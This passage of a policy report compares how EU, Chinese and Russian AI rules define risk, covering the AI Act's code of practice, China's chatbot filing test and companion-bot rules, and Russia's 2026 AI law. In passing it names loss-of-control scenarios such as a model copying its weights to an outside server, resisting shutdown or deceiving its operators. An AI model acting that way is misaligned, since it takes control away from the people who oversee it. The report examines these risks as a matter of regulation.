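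2. **Check during development.** The company runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training compute. Worrying results call for a deeper assessment.

3. **Describe how it could happen.** Loss of control is on the list automatically, so the company can't decide that it is irrelevant. Staff write scenarios, for example one in which a model copies itself to an outside server.

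4. **Estimate the risk.** Staff gather outside evidence, test what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. Independent evaluators normally take part, though the Code allows exceptions.

5. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable.** The company compares the results with its own tiers and adds a safety margin. It should go ahead with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable.

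6. **Otherwise, reduce the risk and start again.** The company may restrict or withhold the model, monitor it more closely, change its behaviour or isolate it from other systems. It then repeats the assessment from step 3.

7. **Report and keep watching.** The AI Office receives a report on the model around the time of release. If the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) escape, even because the model itself sent them out, the company has five days to make an initial report.

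The last step partly fixes the weakness in the Act's definition of a serious incident, because an escape of model weights is reportable as a security breach. Under the Code, signatories should also consider near misses.

Companies still make the most important choice, which is how much risk of losing control to accept. Legislators did not set a maximum acceptable probability, and the Code leaves each signatory to define and justify its own. The AI Office can challenge a weak tier, but it first has to be confident that it understands the model better than the developer does. Some such discretion is hard to avoid when nobody knows how to measure the risk well, and a fixed number in the law might have been worse.

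The Code also focuses on release, requiring the full multi-step process before a model goes on sale and after certain changes, but only lighter tests in between. Detecting a model that was dangerous halfway through training would depend on those lighter tests. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, describes the process more broadly than the Code's wording does, as applying to every major decision, including a large training run.

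Signing a code is voluntary, and the Omnibus confirms that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by Article 55 and must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

### Whose harm the exemptions leave out

The Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by ministries or private contractors. The exemption leaves out people whom intelligence services watch or armies target, including some of those with the most to fear from a state's use of AI. If police also use such a system for ordinary crime, the Act applies, at least to that use.

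This exemption exists partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. But the treaties may not have required so broad an exemption. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about telephone and internet records, that a national security purpose does not by itself put a measure outside EU law. Legislators could therefore have argued for some rules on private suppliers. They chose not to, which suggests that governments were protecting their freedom of action as well as respecting the treaties.

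The Act also gives little protection to people outside the EU. It covers systems sold or used in the EU and systems whose output is used there, so a European company could apparently build a social scoring system that Article 5 bans in the EU and sell it to a foreign government.

The research exemptions matter more for catastrophic risk. One covers AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and another covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. Under Recital 97, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duties on models should also not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exception excludes models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm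 they could do.

A developer that released a model would have to show that it had also managed the risks during development, because the Code covers the whole life of the model. The duties of a developer that kept its most capable model in the laboratory are less clear. Recital 97 suggests that they still apply, but a recital cannot override the articles. Article 2 exempts development before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The developer could therefore argue that it had no duties until release. The research exemption makes sense for a university experiment that cannot harm anyone outside the laboratory, but not for an internal model that could escape.

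### The law in late 2026

The Act applies in stages, and the Omnibus moved the stage that matters most to individuals:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for model providers, and most other provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material |
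| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

Annex III duties were due in August 2026, but legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Until the new date, the hiring chatbot is not legally high-risk, so the duty to report serious incidents and the right to an explanation largely do not apply to it.

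Some applicants will wait longer, because the duties do not cover a system already on the market when they begin unless its design later changes significantly. An employer that buys the chatbot in 2028 could therefore receive a version with none of the required safeguards if the vendor began selling that version before December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

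The AI Office has stronger powers over models than national authorities have so far used over hiring tools. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to a danger. Companies that build products on a model can complain to the Office, but Article 89 does not give the public that right.

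These powers let an official act before anyone is hurt, which is the test of any claim to protect society. However, they concern a model's place on the market, and the Act gives no express power to make a company switch off a model it runs only in its own laboratory.

Fines for model providers can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, the same maximum as for breaking the duties on high-risk systems. A company that neglected the risk of loss of control would therefore face the same maximum fine as one that neglected bias in a hiring tool, and a much lower maximum than one that ran a social scoring scheme.

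In August 2025 the European Commission (2025) listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The big Chinese developers were not on the list.

The power to fine model providers is only four months old, too recent to have produced a useful record of enforcement. National enforcement began slowly. *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (AI Law Wiki, 2026) reports that only eight member states had listed a single point of contact by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for designating authorities.

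The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. For instance, OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models, so the AI Office now supervises both. The Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

#### The Commission's review of the lists

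The Commission has to review the bans and Annex III every year. It missed the first deadline, in August 2025, according to *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The report appeared in May 2026 and drew on 547 consultation responses and 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor had collected, mostly from the media, between January 2024 and May 2025.

Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. The Commission examined about 30% in detail, and two thirds of those involved banned practices or similar abuses. The main finding was that the existing bans did not cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The Omnibus extended the bans to cover such AI within two months.

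Self-help therapy chatbots were harder to classify. Some count as medical devices, and some that manipulate vulnerable users may already be illegal. Most of the others do not fit any use in Annex III, although the people they could harm are those the Act is meant to protect. The Commission decided to monitor these chatbots. Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, objects that such products have already caused documented deaths in Europe. Describing them as entirely outside the lists, as Smith does, is a slight overstatement given the Commission's exceptions, but the complaint about waiting for more evidence is fair.

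The review's method also limits what future reviews can find. The Commission excluded incidents that posed only a hypothetical risk. It can add a use to Annex III only if the use falls within the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as one already listed. These rules suit harms that happen often and leave evidence, but they would exclude a catastrophe that had never happened. In practice, the Act therefore relies on its chapter on models to address catastrophic risk.

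### Can rights be graded like product hazards?

Manufacturers have long graded the hazards of lifts and toys by probability and severity. Critics of the Act argue that this method does not work for rights. Suppose a chatbot treats 2% of 10,000 applicants unfairly. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and an engineer might consider 2% acceptable. But 200 people would still have suffered discrimination, and a court hearing one of their cases would not ask how often it happened to others.

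Severity is even harder to compare. In its May report, the Commission judged AI cameras that detect traffic offences or measure crowds to be less risky than the police uses in Annex III, on the grounds that traffic offences have milder consequences than crimes and that crowd monitoring has no direct effect on fundamental rights. Protesters might dispute the second reason, because cameras can discourage them from assembling even if nobody identifies them. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, observes that AI can harm society's interests as well as individuals'. A scale built around direct effects on particular people will tend to miss the harms to society.

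Defenders of the Act can reply that courts routinely grade interference with rights. Most rights are not absolute, so judges ask how serious an interference is and whether there is a good enough reason for it. More importantly, the Act's risk grade determines only how much precaution a company must take in advance. Data protection and equality law still apply, so each of the 200 applicants can go to court. The Act bans the worst practices outright, without any calculation by the company.

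This reply deals with the charge that the Act permits some discrimination, but it is less convincing about who decides what risk is acceptable. Judges hear both sides and give public reasons, while a provider makes that decision in documents that applicants never see. The postponement makes this worse for now, because the promised precautions are not yet compulsory and rejected applicants can rely only on the older laws.

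### Do the rules on systemic risk divert effort from present harms?

Another criticism is that officials and companies are spending time on dangers that may never happen while AI is already harming people. The Act's timetable partly supports this. The duties on systemic risk have applied since August 2025, but the high-risk rules that protect job applicants will not apply until at least December 2027. The Code also leaves discrimination out of the four risks that signatories must treat as systemic, so a signatory may conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model.

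The delay is weak evidence, though, because the legislators blamed it on late standards and late national authorities, which have little to do with the rules on models. The Code's duties also fall on the few companies with the most advanced models, so they cost a local council or a recruitment firm nothing. Some of the work helps people now, since manipulation is one of the four risks and correcting a fault in a model also corrects it in the products built on that model.

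The diversion argument may become stronger after the Omnibus, because the AI Office now has to supervise both the largest models and many everyday products based on them. The same staff could have to examine a possible loss of control and a chatbot that gives teenagers dangerous advice. The Omnibus requires the office to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget. Figures on how the office divides its staff between models and products would be the most useful evidence for assessing the argument. Assessing the opposite worry, that concentrating on individual rights delayed attention to catastrophic risk, also requires evidence from other countries.

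## How China's regulations and standards define risk

China's government addresses AI risk through binding rules and non-binding guidance, which protect different parties. The rules mostly apply to services that reach the public. They mainly protect the state and public order, although the newest ones also protect users. A national standards committee publishes the guidance, which covers a much wider range of dangers, including weapons and loss of control.

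China has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act. The State Council, the country's cabinet, announced in 2023 that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), a discussion among specialists at a Stanford University project. Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, pointed out in January 2026 that regulators still had to rely on older laws for lack of one. By July the government intended to legislate faster, according to China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). When the standing committee of the national legislature met in November, it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest lawsuits and Antarctica, as People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation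 Organization. AI companies in China therefore still work under a set of narrower documents:

| Document | Status | Date | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules | Binding rule | In force 1 March 2022 | Online services that select, rank or generate content |
| Generative AI measures | Binding rule | In force 15 August 2023 | Providers of generative AI to the public |
| Labelling measures | Binding rule | In force 1 September 2025 | Services that generate or spread AI content |
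| Standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard | In force 1 November 2025 | Providers of generative AI to the public |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Statute | In force 1 January 2026 | Operators of networks |
| AI ethics review measures | Binding rule | In force 2 April 2026 | Organisations whose AI projects need ethics review |
| Companion chatbot measures | Binding rule | In force 15 July 2026 | Providers of chatbots that form emotional ties with the public |
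| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Published 14 September 2026 | Nobody is legally obliged to |

### Rules for services that reach the public

The purpose clause of the 2022 algorithm rules puts core socialist values and national security ahead of the rights of citizens. The socialist values are an official list of twelve, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, and regulators use them as shorthand for acceptable content. The duties in the rules are more mixed, and several protect individuals. Users can switch off personalised recommendations, sellers may not use an algorithm to overcharge particular customers, and delivery platforms must protect the pay and working hours of couriers dispatched by an algorithm.

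The most demanding procedure in the algorithm rules applies only to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". These services must file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and undergo a security assessment. A popular discussion app would easily meet this condition, but a hiring algorithm that damaged thousands of careers might not.

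The CAC and six other bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in 2023. The first paragraph of Article 4, on core socialist values, bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, or promotes separatism. It also bans terrorist propaganda, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and harmful false information. Later paragraphs require measures against discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health, and respect for intellectual property and other people's rights.

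Article 1 of the generative AI measures lists the healthy development of the technology first, then national security and the public interest, then the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. Regulators used almost the same wording three years later for companion chatbots, so the order is weak evidence of their priorities. Article 17 is better evidence because it reuses a condition from 2022. A provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

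The measures cover only generative AI services offered to the public in China. They do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there, or to internal use by the police or intelligence services. They clearly exclude models that companies keep in-house, while the EU's Act leaves some doubt about them.

According to the consultancy PwC (2023), the final measures dropped the draft's fines and its power to terminate a service. Where no other law sets a penalty, officials first order the provider to correct the problem, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the breach is serious. A suspension could cost a company with one popular chatbot more than a fine would.

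Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and assessment. These tasks fall to the government, so the article does not by itself oblige developers to do anything. The amendments also raised the fines for breaking the law's general duties, to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases.

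Ethics review may matter more for catastrophic risk, because it can start during research. Since December 2023, China's general rules on science ethics have required outside experts to re-examine certain projects, including work on algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk. In April 2026 ten ministries added measures specifically for AI. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), also of Han Kun, describe these measures in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* as turning abstract ethical principles into procedures that companies can carry out and officials can check. Much will depend on what ethics committees ask, and a committee used to medical trials may not know how to tell whether a model would resist being switched off.

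### The filing test

Article 17 does not specify how to assess a chatbot. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document, TC260-003, which sets a clear standard for the assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Most of TC260-003 became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. GB/T standards are recommended, but this one supports the compulsory filing process.

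The figures below come from CSET's translation of the 2025 standard. A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through roughly these steps:

1. It samples each source of training data before collecting anything. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy information", it may not use the source. It samples again after collection.

2. It filters all the data and checks what is left. People read at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be clean. Software scans at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean.

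3. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week. The list must include at least 200 for each risk under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

4. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, in every language and medium that the service offers.

5. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model and has people judge the answers. Software judges the answers to another 1,000 or more. In each case at least 90% must be free of all 31 risks.

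6. It tests when the model refuses to answer. The company writes 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, then tries at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

7. It submits the results with its filing, and tests again after any important update.

A chatbot must answer some questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs, so a company cannot pass the assessment by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China. In CSET's translation of the 2024 version, the company could run the assessment itself or hire someone, but its legal representative, its head of safety assessment and the person responsible for legal compliance all had to sign the report, which gives managers a strong reason to be cautious.

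The standard also requires providers to monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information. The 2024 version set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, whereas the 2025 version lets providers choose the limit. A user who repeatedly asks about a banned movement could therefore lose access, even if the chatbot's answers were compliant.

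### What the 31 risks cover

The standard sorts the risks into five groups. The last column multiplies the number of risks in each group by the minimum number of test questions for each:

| Group | Risks | Mainly protects | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | The state and public order | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Individuals and groups | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Companies | 100 |
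| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Individuals | 140 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | Users | 40 |

Judged only by the number of risks in each category, the standard looks almost rights-centred. Sixteen of its 31 risks concern discrimination or other people's rights, while eight fall under core socialist values. Only three of those eight are plainly political: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. The other five include terrorist propaganda, which most governments also worry about, and pornography, which many restrict.

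However, step 5 applies a single pass mark to all 31 risks together. Suppose a company has exactly 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 20 for each of the seven risks to other people's rights. Those 140 questions make up 7% of the total, so a chatbot that answered all of them unacceptably and everything else well would score about 93% and pass, despite defaming people and revealing their private details.

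A chatbot that repeated separatist slogans would be much less likely to pass the safety tests than one that handled privacy badly. Besides the general test, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions about 17 risks, which cover core socialist values and discrimination. A chatbot that failed on just two of the 17 would almost certainly fail this second test. Privacy, defamation and harm to health have no second test, so a good average score can hide a weakness in one of them. Officials can still examine a chatbot themselves and object to such a weakness, so the filing process may be stricter in practice than the pass marks imply.

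Discrimination gets the same double check as state security, which suggests that the test is not purely political. But the questions test for discriminatory text and are not designed to reveal whether a hiring chatbot gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names.

None of the 31 risks is a catastrophe. Instructions for making a nerve agent might count as promoting terrorism, or as "other content prohibited by laws", so the test could catch some dangerous answers. But it would not measure whether a determined user could get those instructions from the model. A chatbot could score 100% and still copy itself to another server, because the test covers only its answers to questions.

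The 2024 version told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests, thresholds or paperwork for these instructions, and the main text of the 2025 standard omits them.

The drafters may have cut the material on catastrophic risk because an assessor could not easily check it, not because officials had lost interest. They also removed the clauses on the supply of computer chips, which the government still cares about. Either way, the document used to decide whether a chatbot can launch now gives companies less reason to think about catastrophic risk than it did in 2024.

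### Protection for users, children and personal data

Chinese law protects individuals most clearly through the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. If only an employer's own staff use the hiring chatbot, the generative AI measures, including their clause on discrimination, probably do not apply. But under Article 24 of the privacy law, a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and refuse a fully automated decision that has a major effect on them. If the applicant sues over misuse of their data, the company must prove it was not at fault.

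Companies face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of their turnover for serious breaches of the privacy law. When a state body breaks the law, its superiors or the data regulator order it to correct the problem, and the responsible officials may be disciplined. Individuals therefore have much better protection against a company than against the police. Prosecutors can also bring public-interest lawsuits when a company has violated the data rights of many people, and in November the legislature passed a separate law on prosecutors' suits.

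The technical standard adds some practical protections. Companies need people's consent to train on their personal information. Users must need no more than four clicks from the main screen to stop a company from training on their conversations. If a service is suitable for children, guardians must be able to limit its use.

Labelling rules require services to mark AI-generated content visibly and to put further information in the file's metadata. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm, the labelling standard is the only mandatory one of four Chinese standards on generative AI from 2025. The metadata identifies the service that produced the content, which helps platforms check for fakes and officials trace the source of rumours.

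The *Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026) contain the most ambitious protections for individuals. They cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, but not customer service bots, work assistants or study tools. Regulators wanted to stop emotional dependence, especially among young people. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people.

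The purpose clause still mentions national security before individual rights, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) shows. But the Chinese version of the Economic Information Daily report sets out six banned activities, and only one of them is mainly about the state:

- producing content that endangers national security or incites subversion or separatism
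- encouraging suicide or self-harm, or abusing users verbally
- tricking people into revealing state, work or trade secrets, or personal information
- showing children content that could lead them into dangerous behaviour, extreme emotions or bad habits
- flattering users excessively or encouraging dependence that damages their real relationships
- manipulating users emotionally into unreasonable decisions

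Providers must remind users after two hours of continuous use, step in when someone shows extreme distress, and give users control over their data. According to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), from the Hong Kong news agency HKCNA, they also may not make replacing human contact or controlling users' minds a goal of the service. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes a complete ban on simulated partners and family members for children. Around the time the rules took effect, Xinhua reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the country's largest AI services, had suspended their agent features, which suggests that companies took the rules seriously.

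China protects users from this harm more directly than the EU, which has so far chosen only to monitor most therapy chatbots. But China's approach also reduces users' privacy, because providers can detect distress or dependence only by analysing intimate conversations, which they must also check for subversive content.

Individuals depend on the authorities to enforce most of these protections. The CAC issued the companion rules with the economic planning, industry, police and market regulators. Under the generative AI measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and report to the authorities, but it has no general duty to inform the people the content harmed. Users can complain to the company and to officials. Regulators can therefore protect people from AI companies quickly when they want to, but individuals have few ways to force regulators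 to act.

In July 2026 the CAC published a draft cyberbullying law that also covers abuse with AI tools, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). The law may add protection, but it imposes no duties unless legislators pass it.

### Weapons, open models and loss of control in the guidance

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers far more than the filing test. The principles in its 2024 version mention the state's sovereignty, security and development interests, the lawful rights of citizens, and humanity.

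The 2024 version proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, and requiring safeguards throughout their life cycle, including during research and development. This threshold would resemble the EU's presumption for models trained with a large amount of computation. It could have changed how China regulates AI because it could apply to a model still in the laboratory, which Article 17 of the generative AI measures cannot. Two years later, the duty to file still depends on whether a service reaches the public.

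Version 2.0 came out in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe several additions for the Carnegie Endowment:

- **Weapons knowledge.** Version 1.0 had already listed the risk that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Version 2.0 describes the route in more detail, including how extremists might use a model that retrieves outside documents. It advises developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data.

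- **Open models.** Anyone can download and alter a model whose weights its developer has published, as many Chinese companies do. The drafters observe that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones, and that a defect in one model can spread to every product built on it. Their only countermeasure is better assessment of how defects spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

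- **Loss of control.** An appendix on trustworthy AI asks for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". Among the suggested safeguards are circuit breakers and a one-click control for extreme situations.

Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* treats grading as one of the two main changes. The grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. A very capable model could therefore get a high grade without having a sensitive use, which is not possible under the EU's list of high-risk uses. None of the three factors refers to a victim. The drafters ask each sector's regulators to adapt the grades, so a health regulator and a media regulator could use them to protect different people.

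Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gave the clearest statement of whom the framework is meant to protect. In a commentary on the CAC's website, reported by China Daily, Wang wrote that it guards the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Wang also thought the aim had shifted from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap". This is one researcher's view, but the regulator chose to publish it. A Wang Yingchun is also listed among the main drafters of the 2025 filing standard, which does not mention humanity's survival. If this is the same person, the difference between the two documents does not come from separate groups of experts with separate concerns.

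TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* replaced version 2.0 in September 2026. Its preface says AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction could exceed human foresight and control. The new version adds an appendix on AI agents, and its principles still make innovation the first priority.

The legal status of the framework has not changed. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a ruler for measuring companies. This informal role matters because companies in China depend on regulators' goodwill. However, it is hard to see how a company could fail, because the tests do not yet exist. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from Chinese state radio, Wang Zhiwei of a CAC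 technical centre said there was still no regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components or the strength of safeguards.

### Which parts of the guidance have become binding

Some of the guidance has become law quickly. Version 1.0 called for rules on labelling AI output in September 2024, and they were in force a year later. Version 2.0 discussed emotional dependence on human-like AI in September 2025. The CAC published draft rules on companion chatbots that December, completed them in April and enforced them from July. It moved this fast even though Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had described it in 2025 as in no hurry to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI.

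The framework may not have caused either change. Jia and Long cite media reports that extreme incidents involving companion chatbots sped up the draft. Regulators could point to real children and distressed users, and the duties they imposed were easy to describe, such as a reminder after two hours. Nobody can yet describe a similarly simple measure that would prevent loss of control.

The guidance on weapons and loss of control has not become binding. None of the binding rules in the table expressly requires a developer to test whether a model could help build a weapon or evade its operators, or to hold back a model that could. Ethics review might lead to such a requirement, but only if committees interpret their task that way. The grading system might also lead to one. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. If sector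 regulators adopted that standard, it could become as hard to avoid as the filing test.

Open models are difficult to reach through China's filing rules because the duty to file falls on whoever offers a service to the public in China. A developer that publishes a model's weights but runs no service may have nothing to file, and a foreign user who downloads them certainly has nothing to file. The binding rules therefore don't really address the framework's concern about malicious copies.

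### Does safety mean censorship?

One reading of Chinese AI policy is that "safety" mostly means censorship, and the filing test supports it. Companies must compile thousands of forbidden words, refuse political provocations 95% of the time and suspend users who persist, while the test's list of risks omits catastrophic ones. Sheehan and Singer, who take the frontier-safety side of Chinese policy seriously, agree that controlling politically sensitive content has been the core driver of the binding rules so far. They also think China currently gives more weight to developing AI than to its risks, in both rhetoric and practice.

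Others see concern about frontier AI growing within a system built for state security. Each version of the framework has treated loss of control at greater length. Sheehan and Singer observe that version 2.0 came out at China's own cybersecurity week, with domestic standards bodies and companies as its main audience. If the purpose were only to impress foreigners, the government would probably have presented it at the United Nations, which met the following week. Sheehan and Singer also suggest that the party fears losing its own control over an AI system that escapes human control, a motive that fits a state-centred government well.

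The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different documents. The censorship reading describes the requirements companies must meet today, while the other describes what government experts worry about and may regulate later. Companies work on the mandatory requirements first, so the censorship reading is the more accurate account of China in late 2026.

It goes too far if it implies that officials mean nothing else by the word. The companion rules are a binding safety measure aimed largely at loneliness and manipulation, and the framework's passages on self-improving AI do not appear to be about censorship. There is also no technical reason to choose between controlling content and testing for other dangers. Labs that already maintain question banks, update them monthly and report the results to a regulator could add questions on biological weapons within weeks.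 Testing for loss of control would take longer, because an assessor would have to observe a model with access to tools over many steps. The filing rules would also have to cover models that have not been released to the public.

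## How Russian strategy and law define risk

Russia's first AI law, which President Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July 2026, deals mainly with the risk of depending on foreign technology. Federal Law No. 243-FZ offers state support to developers of large models under Russian control, provided that the models conform to Russian legislation and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government's first draft, from March 2026, was much broader. It gave citizens rights when companies and officials used AI on them, and it obliged companies to halt dangerous systems. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the law.

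### Policy before the law

Russian policy on AI began with the National AI Strategy, which Putin approved by Presidential Decree No. 490 in October 2019 and amended in February 2024. The decree opens with the aim of speeding up the development of AI. In the English version, CSET's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), Putin orders the government to report on progress every year and to set aside money for the strategy in each budget from 2020 to 2030.

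The strategy's principle of *bezopasnost* ("safety" or "security") concerns harm to people and companies, not state security. It rules out using AI to harm them deliberately and calls for work to prevent or reduce other bad effects.

In October 2021 an alliance of Russian AI companies adopted a voluntary code of ethics for civilian AI. The code addresses loss of control more directly than the strategy's principles do. Under a heading on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, it encourages companies to work together to find out how people might build general AI and to prevent the threats it could pose. It adds that the state should control the use of such systems. The code treats state control as a remedy for loss of human control, but people with reason to fear the state might not share that assumption.

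Putin set up a presidential commission on AI in February 2026. Ilya Paschenko, a law lecturer at Kuban State University, describes it in *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) as effectively an advisory body through which the president's staff will coordinate ministries and technology companies. Its job is to shape policy on introducing AI into social services, the economy and government, so it is more likely to promote AI than to stop a dangerous system.

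### The March draft

The Ministry of Digital Development published its draft on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April. The explanatory note gave three goals:

- faster development and adoption of AI
- the security of the individual, society and the state
- technological sovereignty, which roughly means the ability to manage without foreign suppliers

The second goal repeats wording that Russia added to its constitution in 2020, which makes the federal government responsible for the security of the individual, society and the state when people use information technology. The goal's wording is therefore weak evidence of what its drafters cared about.

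The Moscow law firm KKMP (2026) lists the draft's seven principles in this order: the supremacy of human rights, respect for people's autonomy and free will, a risk-based approach, favourable conditions for AI, technological independence, respect for traditional values, and security. BGP Litigation (2026), another Russian firm, says the security principle covered threats to the constitutional order, citizens' lives and health, property and the interests of the state. Neither the goals nor the principles mention humanity as a whole.

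The drafters were vague about risk. Article 4 tied the requirements for AI models to the possible harm and its scale, and to the security and independence of the state, the environment and other values that the law protects. Article 5 mentioned only the probability and scale of harm. Paschenko objects that the drafters did not define classes or levels of risk, or what should follow when a risk materialises. Each ministry would have had to work out its own approach, so a health ministry and a security service could have used the same law to protect different people.

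The protections for individuals were more specific:

- A company that used AI to sell goods or provide services without human involvement had to tell its customers.
- Anyone who let AI make a decision affecting a citizen's rights had to tell that citizen.
- In cases chosen by the government, people could refuse to deal with AI and get the service another way.
- People could challenge decisions that state bodies had made with AI without first going to court.
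- People could claim compensation for harm from the unlawful use of AI.

Developers also had to remove features that could lead to discrimination based on behaviour or personal characteristics, a requirement that might have covered the hiring chatbot.

Operators of AI systems had to record incidents and test whether people could use the system illegally. If they found a threat to life, health, state security, property or the environment, they had to suspend the system immediately. Officials could carry out unscheduled inspections and issue binding orders. The duty to suspend was broader than its equivalent in Kazakhstan, which covers only banned functions. However, it fell on operators, and it might not have applied to a developer whose model escaped control during training.

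The draft exempted AI used for defence, state security, policing, counter-terrorism and disaster prevention, so it would not have covered police who used a chatbot to track dissidents. The security services would also have helped write the rules for everyone else, because ministries had to clear some of their AI regulations with the Federal Security Service (FSB) and with FSTEC, the service for technical security and export control. The draft gave users a right to know that they were talking to a machine, but a chatbot with more than 500,000 daily users in Russia would have taken on the duties of an "organiser of information dissemination". Messaging services with this status have to store users' messages and give them to the security services, including the FSB, on request.

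### What legislators removed

In June the government replaced the draft with a much narrower bill on supporting AI development. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July.

| Subject | Draft of 18 March | Law of 26 July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI technologies in general | Models with at least 1 billion parameters |
| Citizens' rights | Notice, refusal, appeal and compensation | Removed |
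| Dangerous systems | Operators log incidents and suspend systems | Security duties for developers of "sovereign" and "national" models only |
| Labels on AI content | Compulsory in most cases | Optional for the person creating the content |
| Liability for harm | Shared according to fault | Left to other rules |
| State systems and critical infrastructure | Only "trusted" models approved by FSTEC and the FSB | Government may require sovereign or national models |
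| Cross-border AI | Authorities could restrict or ban it | No such power |
| First provisions apply | September 2027 | September 2026 |

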